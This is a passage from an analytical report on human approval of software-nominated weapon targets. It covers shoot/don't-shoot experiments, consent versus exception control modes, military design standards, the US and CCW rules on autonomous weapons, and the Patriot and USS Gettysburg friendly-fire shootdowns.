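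The two-person rule covers every test and every real alert. That gives officers practice checking each other, but nearly everything they approve will be a harmless test, so the second approval could become reflexive too.

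## Shooting experiments in which most targets are hostile

If the software behind a weapon console works well, nearly every target it proposes is hostile and approval is nearly always right. Psychologists have run shooting experiments with the same imbalance. Participants usually have about a second to decide, so the experiments are a poor match for a prompt that stays open until the operator answers. But they directly measure how often people fire at someone they should have spared.

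### Pressing for every digit except 3

The experiments are based on the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), which Robertson and colleagues published in 1997 to test patients with brain injuries. Digits from 1 to 9 appear on a screen in random order, each for a quarter of a second, with a new one every 1.15 seconds. The person has to press a key as quickly and accurately as possible for every digit except 3, so pressing is right 89 percent of the time. People often press for a 3 by mistake but seldom miss the other digits.

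In *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*, Wilson, Head and Helton (2013) suggest that some friendly fire happens in the same way. When someone fires at one enemy after another, firing becomes routine, and the next figure to appear can set off the movement before the person can stop it. A soldier might then recognise a comrade but shoot anyway, in a slip rather than on purpose.

### Friends in a doorway

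To test the idea, Wilson and colleagues gave a laser gun to 13 adults with little experience of firearms. Each stood in a hallway and watched a doorway about six metres away. Every four seconds, a research assistant in a balaclava stepped into the doorway for about 1.5 seconds and aimed a gun at the participant. A cap worn backwards marked an enemy and a cap worn forwards marked a friend. In one set of 180 appearances, 89 percent were enemies, and in another set of 180, 11 percent were enemies. Participants also did both versions of the digit task.

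| | Responding is right 89% of the time | Responding is right 11% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Friends shot in the doorway | 33% | 1% |
| Wrongful presses in the digit task | 55% | 2% |
| Average time to fire at an enemy | 1.11 seconds | 1.25 seconds |

When enemies were common, each participant met about 20 friends and shot six or seven of them. Participants who fired faster at enemies tended to shoot more friends (a correlation of −0.64). The firing times include the time the assistant took to step into view, so the decision itself took less than a second.

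This task had a fixed rhythm and only one place to look. In *Friendly Fire and the Proportion of Friends to Foes*, Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment closer to combat. Students searched the rooms on one floor of a building, where nine armed people stood in different zones. Those wearing hats were enemies. Each student made four circuits with 11 percent enemies, four with 50 percent and four with 89 percent. They shot significantly more friends at 89 percent than at 11 or 50 percent, which gave similar results.

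However, the experiment had only eight students, and the researchers excluded one as an extreme outlier. When 89 percent of the targets were enemies, each of the other seven students met only about four friendly targets, so the main result depends on roughly 28 encounters.

### Whether there is a breaking point

The jump between 50 and 89 percent made the researchers suspect a threshold, so they looked for one in a laboratory study with 30 students, two of whom they excluded for making too many errors. In *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* (Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2016), the students pressed the space bar for pictures of one military robot and held back for another. Pressing was right for 50, 65, 80 or 95 percent of the pictures, and the students knew the percentage in advance.

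As the share of hostile targets rose, students responded faster and made more wrongful presses. At 95 percent, they pressed in about 70 percent of the cases where they should have held back.

Errors rose mostly gradually, but more steeply at the higher shares of hostile targets. The largest gain in speed came between 65 and 80 percent, and the researchers think a threshold may lie there. Wilson's doctoral thesis, *Friendly fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (2015), also describes a marked rise in errors once more than two thirds of the people in a scene are enemies. But four measured points are too few to distinguish a threshold from a smooth curve that gets steeper. The distinction hardly matters for a console on which 998 of 1,000 proposals are right, because that share is far above any threshold the researchers have suggested.

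### Seeing the target and firing anyway

The evidence is mostly against the view, held by some psychologists, that the monotony of the digit task makes people's minds wander, so that they fail to notice the 3. In the 2016 study, students reported more thoughts about the task when nearly every picture called for a press, and thoughts about other things did not increase. Wilson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people were aware of 99.1 percent of their mistaken presses.

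They favour a model by Peebles and Bothell, in which people switch between responding as soon as anything appears ("click") and identifying the item first ("check"). Each fast, correct response makes clicking more attractive, and each error makes checking more attractive. When almost every item requires a response, people make few errors to learn from and mostly click. A weapon operator might get even less correction, since they could learn that a target was wrong hours later or never.

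Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024), in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, tested whether people see the digit. They showed each digit for a twentieth of a second and then covered it with a pattern. People who had to press for every digit except 3 wrongly pressed for 38 percent of the 3s. People who had to press only for 3s missed about 6 percent of them. The digit was equally hard to see in both cases, so poor vision or wandering attention can explain only a small part of the 38 percent.

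When people had to wait until 450 milliseconds after the digit appeared, they wrongly pressed for 26 percent of the 3s, down from 38 percent. The delay made them less ready to press (a shift in response criterion) but did not measurably change their sensitivity. The remaining errors could have occurred because people prepared the press during the wait and made it on cue.

*Prolonging the response movement inhibits the feed-forward motor program* (Wilson, de Joux and colleagues, 2018) reports that when people had to move a mouse cursor to the item before responding, they made fewer wrongful responses the farther they had to move it, apparently because they had more time to stop. In his thesis, Wilson warns that automated weapons may have the opposite effect by reducing the physical effort of firing.

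The effect of doing a second mental task at the same time is less clear. *Real Life Does Not Always Get in the Way* (Smith, Edgar and colleagues, 2020) describes a shooting simulation by Munnik and colleagues in which participants also had to memorise a list of words. The memory task slowed them down and made them miss more of the targets they should have shot, but they did not shoot more of the wrong ones. An earlier experiment by Head and Helton found more wrongful responses with the same memory task. Smith and colleagues had 35 students listen to a story about a building fire during the digit task and found no significant difference, although in their version the 3 always appeared off to one side, which made it easy to spot.

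### Trained soldiers

Soldiers make these errors too. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017) tested 20 infantry soldiers with live ammunition on a firing range. Targets popped up for 0.6 seconds at distances of 25 to 100 metres, and the position of a white line on each one showed whether to shoot. Soldiers were supposed to shoot at 80 percent of the targets. Before shooting, they spent 49 minutes watching a documentary about trains on one day and doing the digit task on another. They wrongly shot at 32 percent of the no-shoot targets after the documentary and 48 percent after the digit task. Their aim was equally good on both days.

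Head and colleagues attribute the difference to mental fatigue. But the tiring task required soldiers to press for nearly all of about 2,500 digits, so they had also just practised responding to almost everything. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. If practice was responsible, a long run of routine approvals could make an operator more likely to approve a wrong target even without feeling tired. However, mistaken presses did not significantly increase over the 49 minutes of the digit task, which does not look like habituation and suggests that the mix of items matters more than how many a person has already seen.

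Some of the wrongful shots may also have been perceptual errors, since the soldiers had little time to judge the angle of a thin line up to 100 metres away.

*Examining cognition in action* (2025) tested a much larger sample, 356 US soldiers, most of them infantry. They used realistic replica rifles in a simulator that showed 25 armed people and 5 unarmed ones for one second each. The soldiers shot roughly 20 to 30 percent of the unarmed people. Those who did better on the digit task spared slightly more of them, but the correlation was only 0.18, so digit scores account for about 3 percent of the variation in how many unarmed people the soldiers spared. The true relationship could be stronger, because a score based on only five unarmed people per soldier is crude.

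The soldiers said they were motivated and had understood the instructions, so indifference probably does not explain their errors. However, neither military study varied the share of hostile targets, so only the small civilian experiments show that a higher share causes more wrongful shots.

### Training people to hold their fire

If people shoot friends because they can't stop in time, practicing stopping should help. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff tested this with 88 people who played a Nintendo Wii shooting game. In each room they had to shoot at least three armed opponents without hitting the civilians. The Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training* reports that people who were worse at cancelling a response they had already started hit more civilians.

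The researchers then randomly assigned 57 of the players to three one-hour sessions of computer exercises, either in holding back responses or in visual search. Only those who practised holding back shot fewer civilians afterwards. Duke Today (2015) reports that they also shot more of the right targets, which suggests that they had become better at telling targets from civilians and not just more cautious.

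Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* with trained law enforcement officers, who fired live ammunition from their own service weapons. The researchers also reported an improvement.

Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter trial, reported in *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, and registered their analysis in advance. They assigned 73 students to one of two versions of an online exercise. Both groups searched pictures for a person with a weapon, but only one group had to ignore a distracting item. Among the 49 students who finished, the group that had practised ignoring it did no better on a shooting task, either straight afterwards or a month later.

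Harris and colleagues suggest that a keyboard task done at home may have been too relaxed to reveal a benefit. The trial may also have missed one because only 10 of the 24 pictures in the shooting task showed a gun. Participants had to hold back more often than shoot, so shooting had little chance to become routine. The trial is good evidence against a general benefit but weaker evidence about people who fire at nearly everything.

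Trainers who use difficult cases also have to keep changing them. *When does a shock target lose its value?* found that a training target that looked approachable but hid a weapon had lost most of its effect by the third showing. A crew that repeatedly saw the same planted airliner might likewise learn to recognise that one case without getting better at spotting others.

### From the trigger to the approve button

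Time is now a bigger objection to applying this research to weapon crews than the small student samples, because soldiers made errors similar to the students'. Stopping a movement takes a fraction of a second, so an operator who studies a prompt for even a few seconds should almost never approve a target they have recognised as wrong.

That protection depends on the operator using the time. Chrome users could take as long as they liked over a certificate warning, yet they often decided in under two seconds. An operator who approves a prompt the moment it appears is in much the same position as the people watching the doorway, even if the system would have waited a minute.

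The errors also differ in kind. In the experiments the friend was plainly marked and firing was a slip, whereas a console may label an airliner as hostile and lead the operator to approve firing on it by mistake. Bedi and colleagues open their paper with what looks like a mistake, in which an American soldier in the Second World War shot a comrade in dark woods because he took the man's gun for a German one. Better control over when he fired would not have helped the soldier identify the man.

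A console would come close to these experiments if it combined several features:

- The operator approves every target with the same button and keeps a finger on it.
- Prompts arrive quickly and at a steady pace, as they might during an attack by many drones.
- Nearly every prompt calls for approval.
- The operator feels pressure to answer fast, and refusing means holding back a press.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the share of approvals, which researchers varied directly. The cursor experiment supports the concern about a button that takes no effort to reach. The effect of pace is more of a guess. The same 13 people made fewer errors in the doorway task, which showed a new figure every four seconds, than in the digit task, which showed a new digit every 1.15 seconds, but the tasks differed in many other ways.

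A crew that receives three prompts in a shift would not develop a rhythm of approving them. If it approved a wrong target without looking, the cause would more likely be trust in the software or the effort of checking than a failure to stop in time.

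## Consent controls on weapons, and what standards and rules require

Most weapons already require several deliberate steps before they fire. Many of these steps exist to prevent accidents, so a crew can complete all of them correctly and still hit the wrong target.

### From arming to release

An F-16 pilot must move the master arm switch out of its "off" position before a normal weapon release is possible. The pilot then selects a weapon and a target and presses the release button on the control stick. In one common bombing mode, the pilot holds the button down and the computer releases the bomb when the aircraft reaches the right point. Holding the button signals consent, which the pilot can withdraw by letting go before the bomb is released. The master arm switch guards against accidental activation. The release button lets the pilot act on a judgment already made, but it does not require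 the pilot to check the target again.

The trigger on an AH-64 Apache helicopter has two stages. Pulling it to the first stage fires the weapon unless the software detects a problem. If conditions are poor for an accurate shot, for instance because the target lies outside the missile's preferred launch angle, the software inhibits firing. The crew can override this by pulling harder, to the second stage, although some safety inhibitions cannot be overridden. The second stage works somewhat like a risk-triggered prompt, since it matters only when the software has found a problem. But the crew has to judge whether the shot will work, not whether the target is hostile. Someone in the habit of pulling the trigger all the way would also override the inhibition without noticing it.

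The controls on the Patriot air-defence system come closest to the prompts discussed so far. Its computer tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and ranks the threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must press a button to engage each target, and is supposed to decide first whether the computer has identified it correctly. In automatic mode, the computer launches at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator intervenes.

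### Waiting for a yes or for a no

Engineers call it management by consent when a system waits for the operator's approval before acting, and management by exception when it acts unless someone stops it. If the operator does nothing, only the system managed by exception will act.

Suppose an operator gets to a share q of the proposals in time and has a catch rate of c on those. The share of wrong targets that the weapon fires at is then

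by consent: q(1 − c)

by exception: 1 − qc

If the operator reviews 70 percent of the proposals and catches half of the wrong targets among them, the weapon fires at 35 percent of wrong targets under consent and 65 percent under exception. But under consent, the weapon also doesn't fire at 30 percent of the real threats.

If the operator answers every proposal, q is 1 and both formulas give 1 − c. Consent then protects a misidentified airliner no better than a veto does, unless having to approve makes the operator check more carefully.

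Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, had 12 people control one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft in a search for targets. Each person worked manually, by consent and by exception. The computer's advice was always correct for some participants and 95 percent correct for the others, and none of them knew which kind they had. Working by consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives. With so few participants, though, the experiment is weak evidence of how often people catch a rare error.

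Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, has studied similar tasks. In *Operator scheduling strategies in supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007), she and Mitchell gave people different levels of computer support while they supervised several unmanned aircraft. Those who worked by exception, where the computer acted unless they vetoed it, showed signs of automation bias. The levels of support also differed in other ways, so this default may not have been the only cause.

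Another of her experiments helps show when q would fall. In *Developing operator capacity estimates for supervisory control of autonomous vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets. Performance and awareness of the situation dropped significantly with 16 missiles. The researchers suggest that performance suffers once operators are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. Past that point, crews would presumably leave more threats unanswered when working by consent and let more wrong shots through when working by exception.

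None of these experiments followed operators through weeks of approvals, so they can't show whether the advantage of consent lasts once operators become habituated. The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment were managing by consent when they missed conflicts.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, nevertheless recommend consent as a remedy for automation bias because it keeps the operator engaged. They work for a defence contractor and wrote the essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military think tank associated with NATO. The essay reports no experiment and is not NATO guidance. They want operators to do much more than press a button: the display should set out the steps behind a proposal and make operators criticise it and consider alternatives. They make an exception when almost no time is left, as in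 defence against hypersonic missiles, although operators are most likely to approve without looking in those cases.

### Design standards

MIL-STD-1472, the US military's standard for human engineering, lists ways to prevent accidental activation of a control. A designer can cover the control, recess it, make it stiff, or add an interlock so that it works only after another action. The protection must not stop the operator from using the control in the time available. For software, the standard calls for users to confirm potentially destructive entries before the computer acts on them.

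The Pentagon's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) recommends requiring at least two distinct operator actions to start a hazardous function, with the actions designed to make accidental activation unlikely. Its list of software requirements draws partly on STANAG 4404, a NATO agreement on the safety of computers that control munitions.

These provisions are suited to preventing slips, but an operator who mistakes an airliner for a missile will perform both actions, just as nearly everyone in the Chrome experiment who made the first click also made the second.

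The handbook recommends that routine alerts look different from safety-critical ones. But none of these provisions addresses the hazard of operators becoming habituated to the confirmation itself, or limits how many confirmations an operator may receive. A console that required two clicks for each of 500 engagements could satisfy the two-action rule.

### What the United States requires

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires an interface that trained operators can understand, that gives them feedback on the state of the system, and that provides clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The Pentagon issued the current text in January 2023, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) still cited it as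 US policy in May 2026.

Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Software may find, identify and rank the candidates, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt.

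A developer may therefore avoid that review by adding an approval step. The directive contains no test for whether operators using that step would notice a wrong target. The realistic weapon testing it requires could include such a test, but the directive sets no minimum share of wrong targets that operators must catch.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is a non-binding statement that the United States initiated and that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. According to the text that Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train the people who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias.

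Training may help people judge when to rely on an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a target, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets relied on the algorithm more appropriately than 702 comparable members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task. But the cadets may have differed from the public in ways other than training, so the comparison does not show that training made the difference. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it did not test how a crew responds to recommendations near the end of a shift.

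Operators can also make the opposite error to automation bias and reject a machine's correct advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting accurate information from the ship's combat system. Training that only made operators more suspicious of software could make this error more common.

### A treaty text about weapons that don't ask

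Countries also discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has met since 2017.

Much of the group's work concerns weapons that can fire without an operator's consent. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that a weapon that presents targets for an operator's decision is not autonomous as such. On this reading, a consent-to-fire prompt could take a weapon outside the definition, even if the operator approved every target.

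An earlier draft from July 2024 closed this gap by also covering weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". The campaign group Article 36 (2024) supported the clause as a safeguard against loopholes and bad-faith interpretations. The clause had been removed by December 2025.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Hours earlier, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record that the definition depends on what a weapon is capable of doing, not on what its makers designed it to do. The definition might therefore cover a system with both semi-automatic and automatic modes, whichever one its crew was using. However, the chair also distinguished between targets that military personnel have determined for themselves and a broad category from which the weapon picks. If software nominates an aircraft and an operator approves it within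 a second, it is debatable whether the operator has determined the target, and the chair's example, a particular enemy formation that personnel had identified, does not settle the question.

### "Control and human judgment"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, it said states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time. These limits are useful against reflexive approval because they don't depend on anyone's attention at the moment of firing. A weapon that can't engage anything inside a civil air corridor won't fire on an airliner there, even if its operator approves every prompt. The draft also recommended understandable interfaces and training in the weapon's limitations.

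A stronger provision in the November 2024 draft had already been dropped. It would have banned weapons that operate without such control and judgment, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the later text described what states should do to keep control but did not make clear that a lack of control warrants a prohibition.

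In the final week the wording changed again, to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because it considered the text clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. A government that takes this view could accept the text without changing how its operators approve targets.

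The provision on automation bias also became weaker in one respect. Under the May 2025 draft, states were to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it as far as possible, but by December the wording had changed to "prevent and mitigate". A military would have to measure automation bias to detect it, for example with planted cases in exercises, but could claim to be preventing it just by giving a lecture.

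The drafts also included measures to make autonomous weapons reliable, which is desirable but might make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

At least one delegation still welcomed a provision on automation bias during the September session, according to the United Nations transcript. But the December wording may not have survived intact. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

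The directive, the declaration and the December draft largely don't define what makes an approval adequate. They don't specify what evidence about the target the operator must see, how much time the operator must have to examine it, or how many prompts one person may handle. They also don't set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure the rate. An operator who approves a thousand proposals without reading them has clearly not exercised much judgment, but a military would have to devise its own test to establish that.

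The CCW's review conference in November 2026 did not produce binding rules to fill the gap either. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating a set of rules, but the conference works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Russia had argued in September that human control matters but that each state should choose its form, which is what states do for now.

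## Air-defence crews: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Investigators have closely studied three cases in which US air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft. Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg destroyed another F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. People had some control over all three shots, but none of the crews had approved hundreds of engagements in a row.

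Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged that it did this well. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine missiles, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. The two mistaken shootdowns were roughly one error per 20,000 friendly flights, but they were also 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 percent. A crew that judged the software by the thousands of aircraft it had correctly left alone would have trusted it far too much when it reported a threat.

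### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), reports that a symbol on a nearby Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

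The symbol was wrong because the software recognised missiles partly by their flight path, and the descending Tornado met its very broad criteria, which were meant to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The aircraft's IFF system had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about the surrounding air traffic.

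The rules let the crew fire in self-defence without anyone else's approval, and the inquiry found that they had followed those rules. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

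### The F/A-18 and the "second look"

After this accident, commanders wanted a "second look" before a Patriot fired. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how they improvised one. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the computer fires unless someone intervenes, but crews put their launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", so that switch became the consent step, though nobody had designed it for that purpose.

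On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found an F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile. The pilot, whom The Register (2004) names as Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to his aircraft carrier and died instantly.

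Hawley does not say how long the director had to decide, but he describes ballistic-missile engagements as too complex and fast for people to control directly. The director gave his order deliberately but misjudged its effect. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have been harmless because an operator would still have had to authorise the shot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not terminated the engagement after launch, when, in the board's view, he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

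### Hawley on vigilance and trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that the Army was asking for something people do badly. Automation leaves operators to monitor the system, and they cannot stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. When the system works well for a long time, they stop checking it. If something unusual then happens, they have to work out the whole situation within seconds.

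He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of its rules. US policy required "positive human control" of such systems but never clearly defined the term. In his experience, developers and users considered the requirement met if there was a "warm body" at the console.

The argument about trust fits the two shootdowns better than the argument about vigilance. Mackworth's volunteers missed signals while watching a clock hand for two hours, whereas the Patriot crews noticed the signal and responded promptly. They saw no reason to doubt it, though hours of passive monitoring may have left them with too little understanding of the traffic to find one. The evidence on trust is also stronger, because the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently found that the Army had taught crews to trust the system. Hawley also has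 a stake in his explanation, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper.

He does not want to abolish automatic mode. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, a crew that distrusts the computer and tries to control every step could be overwhelmed.

### What changed after 2003

As a first remedy after the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the specific engagement. A controller with a wider view of the traffic can recognise a returning jet, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask for approval. Hawley says the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the war. The batteries fired no more missiles, and luckily Iraq launched no more that they needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

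The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the system, which meant changing the software, displays and training. It also wanted the Pentagon to repair the encrypted IFF mode, which had often failed in exercises before the war, and to create safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off.

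The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that it did not lengthen training substantially, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making similar errors, particularly when events departed from the script.

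### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the Gettysburg was responsible for air defence of the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. A few hours after the carrier's jets attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles, sooner than the Gettysburg's crew had expected. Early on 22 December, local time, the cruiser fired missiles about a minute apart at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

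The Navy published a redacted investigation a year later and a short summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). The details below come from Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which both quote the full document.

| What the crew believed | What was true |
|---|---|
| IFF was working | It had failed intermittently during the deployment, and the people on watch did not know it was failing that night |
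| Link 16, the network that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, was working | It had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening |
| All friendly aircraft had landed | Jets were still on their way back |
| The approaching objects were anti-ship missiles | They were F/A-18s, which the ship had labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly" |

Two other sources of information were impaired. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its equipment.

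The missile system may also have had an automatic safeguard. According to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, the system sends an IFF challenge before every shot and does not fire if the target gives a valid encrypted reply. This safeguard works without anyone's attention, but it still relies on IFF.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that, despite the faults, the investigators found the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shots but did not speak up forcefully. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that they criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology.

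The finding that people had enough information is consistent with the faulty equipment if the people who had that information were not the ones deciding. The strike group's lawyer, for example, noticed friendly symbols on tracks that the crew had identified as missiles. The captain had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain a good one. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group, so the two staffs had little practice working together. The redactions make it impossible to tell exactly what the captain could have known.

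Calls to cease fire also failed. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order a stop until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Others ignored the calls or did not hear them. Since the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, only a very quick order could have prevented the second launch. The investigators still thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped it.

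The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system, some of which also affected other ships, and has started 15 training initiatives.

### How little repetition explains

Neither case resembles the run of approvals that would make a consent-to-fire prompt familiar. In 2003 the coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units and only 11 engagements, so most crews probably never fired. The Gettysburg had been under attack shortly before it shot at the jets, but it had returned to the Red Sea only three days earlier. Houthi forces had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times since October 2023, but the Navy had sent over 30 warships, an average of about seven attempts per ship.

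False information explains more of what happened in both shootdowns. The Patriot crew received no IFF reply from the Tornado, and the Gettysburg's watch did not know that its IFF was failing. Suppose an approaching object is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and that a working IFF system gets a reply from 99 percent of friendly jets and from no missiles. If there is no reply, the probability of a missile is 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 99 percent. If faults prevent half of the friendly jets from being recognised, the probability is only 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67 percent. An operator who doesn't know about the faults could read the whole display carefully and still approve the shot with great confidence.

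The Gettysburg's crew had also just faced real missiles and thought their own jets had landed. Both gave them reason to expect an enemy and to need less evidence before calling an unknown object hostile. In the laboratory, too, people shot more friends when most targets were enemies. Those errors were mainly slips, though, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was hostile.

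Repetition may still have contributed in less direct ways. The Army's board criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills". If nearly every drill ended in a launch, crews could have got into the habit of firing before they saw combat, but the published accounts don't include the number of launches they rehearsed. On the Gettysburg, people may have grown so used to IFF faults that another one no longer seemed worth reporting. Business Insider notes that the investigation also raised ordinary tiredness as a possible factor.

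It is too early to test these explanations against the friendly-fire incidents of 2026. A Kuwaiti fighter may have shot down three American F-15Es, but Air Data News reports that neither government has confirmed this and that the case is still under investigation. Lee (2026), in *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz Due To Friendly Fire*, reports another loss on 4 December, which is too recent for a published investigation.

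### What another prompt could have added

A second yes/no prompt would probably not have saved the Tornado or stopped the Gettysburg from firing, because both crews wanted to fire at what they took for a missile. Requiring the Patriot crew to re-enter the target information would only have made them copy the display's error.

The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is different because the tactical director had not decided to fire. A prompt reading "Launch now?" would have shown him what his order was about to do. He might still have said yes, since his display showed a ballistic missile, but he would have made the decision himself.

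An enforced delay could have helped the Tornado, because the system would probably soon have reclassified it. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay would have left the crew less time to destroy it.

A prompt could also have shown how weak the evidence was. The Patriot console might have warned that the battery lacked one set of IFF codes, so an aircraft's failure to reply was weaker evidence than usual that it was hostile. The Gettysburg's console could have shown that Link 16 had recently been down. Warning of the ship's IFF fault would have been harder, because software can only report a fault that it or someone on board has detected.

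As with the Hawaii alert, requiring approval from someone with different information would have been even more useful. Staff on the carrier should have been able to find out which jets had not landed, and a controller outside the Patriot battery might have recognised the Tornado.

Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, which gives them a brief chance to undo an approval. This works only if someone discovers the error in the seconds before impact and reaches the person who can stop the missile. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, a warning went out over the radio circuit, but no order to stop the missile came in time.

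## Approving targets that software has nominated

The Patriot and Gettysburg crews made only a handful of decisions to fire. Officers who select targets for an air campaign can decide on dozens of targets in a day, and software now nominates many of them. Their work is the closest real equivalent to a long run of consent-to-fire prompts. But they often approve a target some time before anyone launches a weapon, and other people may review it in between.

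### Twenty seconds per person in Gaza

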